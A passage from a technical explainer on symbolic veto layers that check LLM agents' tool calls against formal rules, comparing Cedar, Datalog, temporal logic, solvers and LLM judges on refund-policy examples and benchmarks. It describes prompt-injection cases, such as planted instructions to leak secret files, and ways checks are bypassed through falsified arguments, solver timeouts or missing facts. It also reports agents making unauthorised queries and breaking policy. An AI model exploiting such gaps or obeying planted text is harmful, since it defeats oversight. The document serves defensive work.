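# Symbolic veto layers over LLM agents: building them, resolving conflicts between agents, and checking what they cover

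## What a veto layer is and what it can enforce

A symbolic veto layer is a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools, checks each action the agent proposes against explicit rules, and can block the action before it takes effect. The agent is a large language model (LLM) that can issue tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `process_refund` with an order number and an amount. Some calls only read information, but the layer exists mostly for state-changing calls, which do something outside the agent, such as pay money, delete files, or move a motor. The layer is called symbolic because its rules are conditions in a formal language that a computer evaluates the same way every time.

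Veto layers are needed because many tools will run any well-formed request. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes an airline cancellation tool that may check only that the booking exists. If the fare rules forbid the cancellation, the tool cancels anyway and returns no error, and the agent may report success. The model is instructed to follow a document containing the airline's policy (the requirements as people wrote them), but models break such policies often enough to matter.

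Computer security had this component, called a reference monitor, long before language models. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* credit it to Anderson (1972). A reference monitor intercepts every event relevant to the policy, blocks any event that would violate the policy, and is protected against tampering.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer returns a camera to an online shop and asks for $640 back. The model reads the conversation and outputs a call to `process_refund` with the order number and the amount. The call is text in a fixed format, and another program has to run the function, so the call can be checked before it runs.

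The first part of the layer intercepts the agent's tool calls. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's documentation for a commercial product, describes a gateway, which is a server through which the agent reaches its tools. The gateway submits each request to a policy engine before letting it through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called FORGE, in which code inserted at the points where the agent software dispatches tool calls suspends each call until a verdict comes back.

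Next, the layer needs the facts its decision relies on, and how many it needs depends on the rule. A tutorial from AWS permits `process_refund` when the amount is below 1000, which the layer can check from the call alone. The $640 refund passes, but it would also pass if the camera had cost $64, because the rule doesn't use the order record. To catch that error, the layer has to look up what the customer paid. Reddy and colleagues wrote checks that read the operational database in this way. FORGE collects facts about the action, the identity behind it (from validated credentials) and its history. It stores the history as a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before deciding, the monitor waits until the graph includes everything that led to the call.

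The policy engine then evaluates the rules on those facts. In FORGE, one applicable refusal overrides any number of permissions, a convention known as deny-overrides. If no rule forbids the call and at least one permits it, the call goes through. If no rule applies, the engine applies a default. Suppose one rule permits refunds below $1,000 and another forbids refunds larger than the payment. If the camera cost $899, the layer releases the call and the tool issues the refund. The result becomes a new fact that the layer can use to check a second refund on the same order. If the camera cost $64, the refund is larger than the payment, so the function never runs and the agent receives the reason for the refusal instead of a result.

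The main attraction here is that one doesn't have to trust the model, though one still has to trust a fair number of other things. Palumbo and colleagues trust the intercepting code, the machinery that tracks dependencies and the monitor itself, and they assume that the rules faithfully express what the user wanted. Their guarantee also requires that the facts be true, which in the refund case means trusting the order database and whoever maintains it. One must trust the tool too, because if `process_refund` also closes the customer's account, the layer has approved an effect that no rule covered. Finally, the agent must have no way to edit the rules or the layer's memory, which prevents some convenient setups, such as giving it a command line with write access to the rule files.

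### How it differs from prompts, trained refusals, filters and sandboxes

A prompt instruction such as "never refund more than the customer paid" is part of the same text as everything else the model reads, and the model may or may not follow it. Palumbo and colleagues ran a small test of this with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent had to summarise a document and email the summary, but the document contained planted instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. With only a prompt against leaking, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With rules enforced at the tool boundary, no files got out. Five trials on a small model from 2025 don't show how often current models would follow such planted instructions. But even with a better model, if a prompt is the only safeguard and the model ignores it, nothing else blocks the action.

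A trained refusal is a disposition the developer has put into the model's weights. It may be much more robust than a prompt, but it is general, and training doesn't include the facts of a particular case, such as that a customer already got a refund on Tuesday.

Reddy and colleagues distinguish their checks, which run before a write to the database, from output filters, which typically screen the model's text after it has responded. A refund call with the wrong amount contains no objectionable text, so an output filter would not flag it. Reddy and colleagues also exclude using a second LLM to judge the first, because the judge's answer can also vary from run to run.

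Sandboxes are the mechanism most similar to a veto layer. A sandbox limits which files, networks or tools a process can reach at all, for example by forbidding all external email. Palumbo and colleagues object that this is too coarse, because an email sent with the same tool may be harmless when its text derives from a public document and harmful when it derives from a confidential file plus an untrusted web page. This is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but a veto layer usually needs one too. If the agent can open its own connection to the payment provider, the gateway checks only the calls the agent sends through it.

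### Complete mediation, least privilege and the three verdicts

Complete mediation is the condition that every route to an effect passes through the check. In the standard source, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed it among eight design principles and called it the primary underpinning of a protection system. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in between. The same problem arises when an agent relies on approval it got for a refund an hour ago.

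Least privilege, from the same list, is the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. For the refund agent, this means supplying `process_refund` and a tool to read orders, but withholding a general tool for writing to the database. Withholding tools limits the damage the agent can do and reduces the number of rules people have to write. A veto layer can apply the principle more finely than a list of tools can. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) notes that rules that depend on the state of the application allow a finer notion of minimum access. For example, a rule could let the agent refund only up to what the customer paid, which is a smaller privilege than permission to refund any amount.

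A third principle on the list, now called default deny, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a forgotten permission is noticed quickly because a legitimate user complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets the forbidden action through and may never be revealed by normal use. By contrast, when a check crashes in Reddy and colleagues' system, the system records the error and lets the call proceed, which keeps bugs in the checks from blocking legitimate work. That is defensible for an experiment on task success, but for payments it seems better to block the call.

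A rule engine produces two verdicts, allow and deny. In practice, a veto layer also needs a third, escalate, which hands the decision to a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the underlying device a "prescript", a rule one must follow before access, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. They also describe an airline that might withhold passenger lists from its reservation agents so that the right level of management reviews a police request for a list.

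Engineers can build escalation out of the other two verdicts. One of FORGE's example rules denies a protected call until an approval is on record, and AWS similarly supports conditions that require an approval earlier in the session before a transfer. For example, the layer can refuse a $5,000 refund and notify a supervisor. Once the supervisor's approval is recorded as a fact, the same call passes on the next attempt. The approval has to arrive through a channel the agent cannot write to, because otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule by claiming that the supervisor agreed.

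### What a monitor that can only stop things can enforce

There are some requirements that no veto layer can enforce, however good its rules. Schneider identified them for monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy.

The result turns on a distinction between two types of requirement. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. "No refund exceeds the customer's payment" is one. If a run violates it, there is a definite moment at which the violation occurs, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens, as in "every customer who returns an item eventually gets a refund". However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come next. Writing $P(\sigma)$ for "run $\sigma$ satisfies the requirement", Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security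 Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give the definitions as follows:

- Safety: if $P(\sigma)$ is false, then $\sigma$ has a finite beginning $\sigma'$ such that $P(\tau)$ is false for every run $\tau$ that starts with $\sigma'$.
- Liveness: every finite run $\sigma$ has some continuation $\tau$ for which $P(\tau)$ is true.

Schneider argues that a monitor can enforce only safety requirements, which are those whose every violation shows up in some finite beginning of a run. A monitor sees only the steps so far and the step now proposed, so if it is ever going to reject a run, it must do so after finitely many steps and based on those steps alone. It also cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the run might end there. The refund that is merely late shows no violation in any finite beginning, because the run could still issue it later,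 and halting the run would make the failure permanent.

His example from electronic commerce is a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller can stop acting.

Schneider showed that adding a deadline does not let a monitor enforce the late refund. "Within ten days" is formally a safety property, because the bad thing has happened if day eleven arrives without a refund. But the monitor would have to stop the run from reaching day eleven, and it has no control over the clock. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

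A veto layer also cannot exactly enforce restrictions on information flow, but for a different reason. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained had the secret been different, which a monitor cannot determine from a single run. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule. FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on every message in the history the model received, so it can block an external email because a confidential file is in that history, even if the file had no influence on the text. The stricter rule leads to benign blocks, which are refusals of acceptable actions.

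Blocking harmless calls doesn't violate a safety property, because ruling out more runs never does. Even a layer that refuses every call satisfies all safety properties. For the same reason, two monitors in a row enforce the requirements of both. A veto layer typically refuses one call and lets the agent carry on, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. This difference matters little, because Schneider also considered monitors that may either notify the program or halt it, and found that the set of enforceable policies stays the same.

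### Monitors that insert and hold back actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. Their "edit automaton" can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. Together, these abilities let the monitor handle a series of actions like a database transaction. It holds the actions back while the program continues as if they had been accepted, then releases them all once the series turns out to be acceptable.

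Suppose a rule requires every refund to have an entry in the accounts. If the agent issues the refund first, the rule is broken at that moment, but the next step might fix it. This is a problem for a monitor that can only stop the agent. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent writes the entry, then release both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, meaning one where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through acceptable states infinitely often. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

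This result is weaker than it sounds. The automaton can enforce the audit rule by blocking all actions until the audit happens, and the proof works only if the empty run, in which nothing ever happens, counts as acceptable. An empty run is not acceptable to a customer waiting for a refund. To guarantee the refund, the layer would have to issue the payment itself, with the payment credentials and the authority to use them. Some other liveness properties can't be enforced even in theory, such as "every resource that someone opens eventually gets closed" when there are two or more resources.

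Holding back an action also fails when the agent needs a real response to continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. Much of what LLM agents do depends on real responses in this way. Smaller edits are practical. For example, FORGE can add a credential to an outgoing web request on the server side.

### Two benchmarks: τ²-bench and AgentDojo

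An evaluation has to measure useful work as well as safety, because a layer that blocks everything is perfectly safe. Much of the evidence on veto layers comes from two benchmarks.

τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced, puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker with a written policy, a set of tools and a customer played by another LLM. It has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In retail and airline it scores whether the agent left the database in the correct final state and told the customer the required information, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) sets out; in telecom it scores whether the final state passes a set of programmed checks, such as whether the phone service works again.

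That makes it an indirect test of compliance. An agent that skips a required confirmation can still pass if it ends with the right database. The simulated customer also adds noise. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors in 40% of conversations in the older retail domain and critical errors in 12%. According to Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in these domains on the first try, which leaves little room for scores to rise. Sierra has also corrected many of the original tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

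*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents resist prompt injection, in which data the agent reads during a task contains planted instructions. It combines 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants the money sent elsewhere. The benchmark reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code determines each outcome from the state of the simulated environment, because an LLM judge might be misled by the same planted text.

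Attack success and benign utility have to be read together. When Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE's rules to an agent whose only defence was repeating the user's request, attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but benign utility also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A low attack success rate also applies only to the attacks tested. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence, because it is easy to build a defence that stops one fixed set of attacks.

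## Choosing an engine: permission rules, Datalog, temporal logic and solvers

The policy engine is the part of the layer that turns rules and facts into a verdict. Engines differ mainly in what information a rule can use. Suppose the online shop's refund policy has four clauses:

- **Cap:** each refund must be under $1,000.
- **Approval:** a manager must have approved a refund for that order.
- **Time limit:** the approval must come before the refund, and at most 24 hours before it.
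- **Total:** all refunds on an order together must not exceed what the customer paid.

The layer can check the cap from the call alone. The approval and the time limit depend on earlier events, and the total depends on earlier refunds and the order record.

### Permission rules: Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for permission rules that AWS developed. AgentCore Policy, the commercial product whose gateway intercepts tool calls, uses it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the product's full release to 3 March 2026. In Cedar, the cap looks like this:

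```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

Here `principal` is whoever makes the request, and `context.input` holds the arguments of the call. A rule is either a `permit` or a `forbid`. Cedar denies requests by default, a `forbid` overrides any `permit`, and the order of the rules doesn't matter (AWS, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*). A team can therefore add a prohibition without rereading the existing permissions.

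One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The order date is an argument of the tool call, so the model writes it. If the model gives too recent a date, the refund passes. AWS notes elsewhere in the same article that the model can't change a claim in the user's identity token but can change the arguments. A rule that relied on an argument called `approved` would have the same weakness.

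Cedar evaluates each request by itself. Two identical refund calls get the same verdict even if a manager approved only one of them. Cedar can enforce the approval, the time limit or the total only if another program looks up the facts and attaches them to the request as trusted data. The Cedar rule is then easy to write, but the other program has to do the hard part, which is keeping track of approvals and refunds.

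This narrowness makes Cedar predictable. It has no loops and no stored state, so evaluation always ends, and in common cases the time grows only linearly. AWS can also translate the rules into formulas and prove facts about all possible requests, for example that a certain rule can never permit anything. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway uses a related technique to leave out those the rules would refuse whatever the arguments.

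### Datalog: FORGE

A Datalog program is a set of if-then rules that derive new facts from known ones. The engine applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. FORGE, the research system that stores an agent's history as a graph, uses Datalog for its rules. The whole refund policy fits in two of them, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
ApprovedInTime(a, order) :- DependsOn(a, e), ManagerApproval(e, order, t),
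                            Time(a, now), now - t <= 86400.

Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), amount < 1000,
            ApprovedInTime(a, order),
            Paid(order, paid), RefundedSoFar(order, total),
            total + amount <= paid.
```

Here `a` is the proposed refund, `e` is the earlier approval, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in 24 hours. `DependsOn(a, e)` corresponds to a path in FORGE's graph and guarantees that the approval came first. The layer has to supply the times and the two amounts as facts.

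`RefundedSoFar` should come from the order database, because the facts FORGE takes from its graph cover only the events that the proposed call may depend on. If another agent refunded $300 on the same order and that information never reached this agent, a sum over the graph would omit the $300.

Because the rule is an `Allow`, a missing order record stops the refund under default deny. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so without the record `Paid` is false and the engine doesn't derive `Allow`. If the check on the total were instead a `Deny` rule that applied when refunds exceeded `paid`, it would not apply without the record, and some other permission could let the refund through.

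Datalog's distinctive strength is recursion, meaning rules that refer to themselves. Palumbo and colleagues use it to track influence through the graph:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

Untrusted input is tainted, and so is anything that may depend on something tainted. Two rules of the same form derive `HasSecret` from sensitive input. The last rule denies any message that is both tainted and secret if it is addressed to an outsider. FORGE therefore refuses an email to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted web page and a confidential file. The rules work for dependency chains of any length, such as when a document shapes a summary and a second agent reads that summary before writing the email. A refusal comes with a trace of the facts behind it, which the agent can use to try something else.

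Datalog evaluation always ends on a finite set of facts and gives a single result, provided that no fact depends on its own absence. This guarantee covers only the rules. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including text classifiers, which can be slow or wrong. Developers can check Datalog rules for contradictions before deployment, although Palumbo and colleagues note that these checks are not always complete for recursive rules. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took only 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side.

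On τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times on each airline and retail task, with and without FORGE. Every agent had the written policy in its prompt. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Success in those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points, which is enough to account for the entire average gain on airline tasks. A model that breaks the policy less often would therefore benefit less from FORGE.

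Another of their experiments is closer to the approval clause. In MALADE, a multi-agent system that studies drug side effects, an agent must register for approval before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. The approval holds only for the agent session that obtained it. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. A refused agent typically registered and tried again, which raised the average time per run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

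The AgentDojo results suggest that the choice of rules matters more than the choice of engine. Palumbo and colleagues ran two rule sets in FORGE, both on an agent that also repeated the user's request as a defence. One rule set, from the FIDES system, refuses consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The other, their own, checks whether the user asked for the action and where its arguments came from. They also tested a much simpler defence, in which an LLM reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use.

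| Defence on AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| plus an LLM-chosen list of tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| plus FORGE with the FIDES rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| plus FORGE with argument-level rules | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Moving from the tool list to argument-level rules lowers attack success by about two percentage points and useful work by about eleven. That may be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments but not for one that drafts meeting notes. Anyone planning a Datalog layer should probably first measure how well the simpler tool list performs.

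### Temporal rules: Dogwood

Temporal rules set conditions on a sequence of events, such as that something happened earlier, within the last hour, or no more than three times. Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, adds such conditions to Cedar, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's interpreter checks the temporal condition against the event history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field of the request.

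Suppose the shop has a tool, `approve_refund`, that puts a refund to a manager and returns the manager's decision. The cap, the approval and the time limit then fit in one rule:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Shop___approve_refund"::response {
    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
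    output.approved: true
  }
}
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

The temporal condition holds if the approval tool returned a positive answer for the same order within the last 24 hours. As written, one approval covers any number of refunds on that order until it expires. A rule can prevent this with the `since` operator, described in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, by requiring that no refund has completed since the latest approval.

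Dogwood can also add up amounts, but the rule's author has to choose whether to sum requests or responses. The engine records a request event when it authorises a call and a response event when the tool succeeds. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 limit on transfers, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, before any of them has finished. A rule that sums responses allows all three because no responses have been recorded yet, while one that sums requests refuses the third. Summing requests is safer but has a small drawback, because a refund that the engine authorised but the payment provider rejected still uses up part of the allowance.

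AgentCore cannot enforce the shop's total, even with a correct sum. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each time window is limited to 24 hours and the history to a single session, whose identifier the caller chooses. The sum therefore omits a refund from last week. Starting a new session also removes the earlier approval from the history, so the layer refuses a refund it should allow, and removes the earlier refunds, so it allows one it should refuse. The total belongs in the order database, where it persists across sessions and weeks.

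Temporal rules can also take longer to evaluate as the event log grows. Cedar's automated proofs don't cover temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. AgentCore allows up to 25 temporal policies per engine, each with up to three temporal operators. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends all open sessions, because their recorded history no longer matches the rules.

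### Agent-C: checking the trace with a solver

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, took a different route to the same kind of rule. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a trace, which is a list of the agent's tool calls with their arguments, their results and any relevant state at the time of each call. Its most useful rule form is `Before`:

$$\forall t\,\big[\,(T_t = P \wedge \phi_1) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(T_{t'} = P' \wedge \phi_2)\,\big]$$

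$T_t$ is the tool the agent calls at step $t$. The formula requires that before the agent calls tool $P$ under condition $\phi_1$, it has called tool $P'$ under condition $\phi_2$. For the shop, $P$ is `process_refund`, $P'$ is `approve_refund`, $\phi_1$ is always true, and $\phi_2$ requires the same order number and a positive answer.

The variable $t$ counts steps, not clock time, so `Before` can express the order of events but not the 24-hour limit. Agent-C gets facts outside the trace from read-only functions that the tool developers provide. In the retail tests, one such function checks whether a refund goes to the original method of payment. A function that returns the hours since the approval would let Agent-C check the time limit, and two more that return the amount paid and the amount already refunded would let it check the total. With these three functions, Agent-C could express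 all four clauses.

To check a proposed call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It passes these to Z3, an SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. The formulas don't specify what happens later in the run, so Z3 checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. If a rule requires approval before a refund and the agent proposes a refund without it, no continuation can satisfy the rule. Z3 then finds the formulas unsatisfiable, and Agent-C discards the call.

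Agent-C also has an `After` form for rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it". Opening the file passes the check because the agent could still close it later. If the agent finishes with the file open, Agent-C can only mark the session as having ended in error, which is Schneider's limit on liveness properties again.

After a rejection, Agent-C gets the model to produce another call. With open-weight models, it removes the rejected tokens and has the model continue from the last acceptable point. Commercial models don't expose enough of their internals for that, so Agent-C prompts them again.

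Kamath and colleagues tested five models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and added 34 adversarial tasks, 17 each in the retail and airline domains, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, every run of every model conformed to the rules. Any correct monitor should enforce its own rules every time, so this result is evidence that the implementation works, but it doesn't show whether the rules captured the whole policy. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the customer's harmful goal in 29.4% of the retail adversarial runs (five of 17 tasks), even with the policy in its prompt.

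The agents also completed more tasks without breaking a rule. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the ordinary retail tasks, and GPT-5's rose from 38.0% to 42.8% on the airline tasks. Part of the gain may come from tasks that the unrestricted agent finished by breaking a rule, which these rates don't count as completed. The checks made runs slower, and with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 seconds to 480.

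### What a solver adds, and what "unknown" must mean

The total is the clause with arithmetic in it. Suppose the customer paid $899, the shop has already refunded $300, and the agent proposes another $640. Call the facts $F$ and the rule $R$:

$$F:\ \text{paid}=899 \,\wedge\, \text{refunded}=300 \,\wedge\, \text{amount}=640$$

$$R:\ \text{refunded}+\text{amount} \le \text{paid}$$

$F$ and $R$ together would require $940 \le 899$, so they are unsatisfiable and the layer refuses the refund. A solver is unnecessary here because one comparison in ordinary code gives the same answer. Solvers become useful when some values are not yet fixed. In Agent-C, the rest of the run is still open. A rule author can also leave the whole request open to check, before deployment, whether any refund could satisfy the rules.

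Open values can also cause mistakes. Agent-C allows a call if $F \wedge R$ is satisfiable. An engineer could instead check for violations, allowing the call only if the solver proves $F \wedge \neg R$ unsatisfiable. The two methods give the same verdict when all the facts are present. But if the database lookup fails and `paid` has no value, the Agent-C check lets the refund through, because the solver can satisfy the rule by setting `paid` to 940. The violation check blocks the refund, because setting `paid` to zero would break the rule. Anyone who uses the Agent-C form should therefore confirm that every value the rule needs is present before calling the solver.

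A solver can also fail to answer. It will finish on linear arithmetic over a handful of known numbers, but rules that range over all steps of a run, multiply unknown integers or combine strings with arithmetic can make it return "unknown" or run out of time. Neither outcome is evidence that the call is acceptable, so the layer must refuse the call or hand the decision to a person. Otherwise anyone able to make the query hard enough could get past the check.

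Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, handles this correctly by discarding a call unless the solver returns "satisfiable" within two minutes. The bug is easier to introduce when the solver searches for violations, because the natural code blocks a call only if the solver finds one, so calls go through whenever the solver times out. Two minutes is a long time for a customer waiting in a chat, so a shop would probably set a much shorter limit and accept some extra harmless calls being blocked.

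### A second model as judge

Some requirements depend on what people said. A shop may require that the customer explicitly confirmed the refund, and no database field can settle whether "yeah, go on then" was a confirmation. Symbolic rules usually handle language by matching words. *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, by Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues, describes a shopping assistant that turns requests into logical facts, which a solver accepts only if they are consistent with a rule base. If a user asks for coats for a business meeting and the model adds a filter for suits, the solver rejects the filter because the word "suits" is not in the request. This works well against invented filters, but it would also reject a correct filter if the user had described suits in other words.

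Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) make the same complaint in *POLICYGUARD* about an earlier Datalog policy from Palumbo's group, which tested airline customers' messages against lists of keywords. In their system, PolicyGuard, a second LLM checks each state-changing call before it runs, but not calls that only read data. This LLM receives the conversation, the proposed call, the full policy text and a checklist that another LLM generated in advance for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also gives the agent one to three sentences on what to do next.

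Kang and colleagues also give a formal argument for using the history. Let $p(H, A)$ be the probability that call $A$ complies with the policy, given the history $H$. A guard that has only $A$ to go on must have a higher expected squared error than one with the history, and the difference is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A) \mid A)\big].$$

If half of a set of identical refund calls have prior approval, this comes to 1/4, the same as guessing. The argument applies to plain Cedar, but not to engines that keep a record of earlier calls. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy as depending on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. In their catalogue, ten of the 29 need only the lookup, which FORGE or Agent-C could check. The other 19 involve the conversation, where a language model has an advantage. When they removed the dialogue from the judge's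 input, the share of runs that succeeded on tasks requiring a booking or change fell from 26% to zero.

Their main test used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with the same model as agent and judge, and counted a task only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Adding the judge raised success from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 reviewing its own calls with the same policy and checklist reached only 50%. In retail and telecom, which they tested only with GPT-5.4, the agent passed one more task out of 114 in each domain with the judge.

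The judge's errors are harder to count because Kang and colleagues label each call by its task, not by whether the call itself was proper. On the 24 tasks where the right outcome was a refusal, the judge passed none of 14 state-changing calls with GPT-5.4, one of four with Sonnet 4.6, and one of 19 with Gemini. Without the checklist, it passed five of 10, two of three, and eight of 25, so the number of false passes depended heavily on the checklist.

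With GPT-5.4, the judge blocked 44% of 247 calls. By subtraction, about 95 of those blocks fell on tasks where the customer was entitled to some booking or change. Many may have been correct at the time, for example because the agent hadn't yet asked for confirmation. Success on these tasks did not fall, but each run took nearly four extra turns. Some false blocks probably came from an error in the checklist, which listed three free bags where the policy grants four.

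Pressure from the user or from planted text made the judge less reliable. With GPT-5.4, the agent handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts under normal conditions. That number fell to 21 when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, to 22 with a planted note of pre-approval in the tool results, and to 23 with a false claim of verified identity. The judge still helped, since the unguarded agent did worse in every case (18 at best). But the false claim of a supervisor's approval bears directly on the shop's approval clause, and a rule that checks for a recorded approval is unaffected by what the customer says.

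LLM judges seem to be particularly weak at handling numbers and dates. In *VerAct*, Nguyen compared ways of checking agents' actions against constraints such as medication limits and financial thresholds, using four LLMs over 28,080 episodes. Having an LLM verify the actions lowered performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes the failures to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). VerAct, in which an LLM proposes actions and a symbolic checker verifies them, succeeded in 80.1% of episodes with no constraint violations, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that an LLM wrote as code.

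Nguyen's result and PolicyGuard's come from different tasks, which may explain why they seem to conflict. VerAct's constraints are about quantities and prerequisites, which symbolic checkers handle best, while much of the airline policy is about what the agent asked and how the customer answered. Newer models probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than Nguyen's did, but there is still little reason to have a model add up refunds when a database can do it.

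The shop can combine symbolic rules with a model. The rules check the cap, the approval, the time limit and the total, using facts from the order database and the approval record. The model judges whether the customer confirmed, and its answer can only add a refusal. If someone fools the model, it still cannot release a refund that the rules forbid. At worst, the model alone can let through an unconfirmed refund or block a good one. Existing engines support this arrangement. FORGE rules can call a classifier, and AWS lets a Dogwood rule call an outside service, such as a content-safety filter, and decide based on the score it returns.

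| Engine | Refund clauses it can express | Time per decision | Does evaluation always end? | Analysis before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules (Cedar) | Cap; the others only if another program attaches trusted facts | Linear in common cases | Yes | Strongest: automated proofs about all possible requests |
| Datalog (FORGE) | All four, given times and amounts as facts | Median under 1 millisecond | Yes, on finite facts | Checks for contradictions and redundancy, incomplete for recursive rules |
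| Temporal rules (Dogwood in AgentCore) | Cap, approval and time limit; total only within one session and 24 hours | Can grow with the event log | Yes, on a finite log | Cedar's proofs don't cover temporal conditions |
| Temporal rules with a solver (Agent-C) | All four, given lookup functions | Up to a two-minute timeout; tasks took 44% longer with Qwen3-32B | No, so it needs a timeout | The solver can search for contradictions but may return "unknown" |
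| Second model as judge (PolicyGuard) | All four in principle, plus what people said, without a guarantee | One model response per state-changing call | Yes, but the verdict can be wrong or vary | None; only testing |

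## Turning a written policy into rules that work

An engine enforces whatever rules it gets, including wrong ones. Most policies start as prose, and language models now do much of the translation into rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may omit a clause, add a rule the policy doesn't support, or misstate a condition.

Turning a written policy into working rules takes five steps: splitting the policy into clauses, binding each clause to tools and conditions, checking the candidate rules, replaying them on past runs, and deploying them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on what goes wrong. Its compiler, also called NOMOS, uses a model only to extract candidate rules from the clauses, and the paper counts the defects in those rules.

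### Splitting the policy into clauses

NOMOS splits the policy with ordinary code and records which section each clause came from, so an engineer can trace any rule back to its source. Some clauses contain several requirements and need further splitting. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants in which an LLM breaks such clauses into rules with one condition and one remedy each.

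Splitting a rule too far changes its meaning. The airline policy in τ²-bench allows a cancellation if any one of four things is true: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. If each of these became a separate requirement, the layer would refuse every cancellation that didn't meet all four. NOMOS keeps them in a single condition, `cancellation_ineligible`. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), instead has a model write yes/no questions for each tool, then calls the model again to produce a formula that joins the answers with "and", "or" and "not".

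### Binding each clause to tools and conditions

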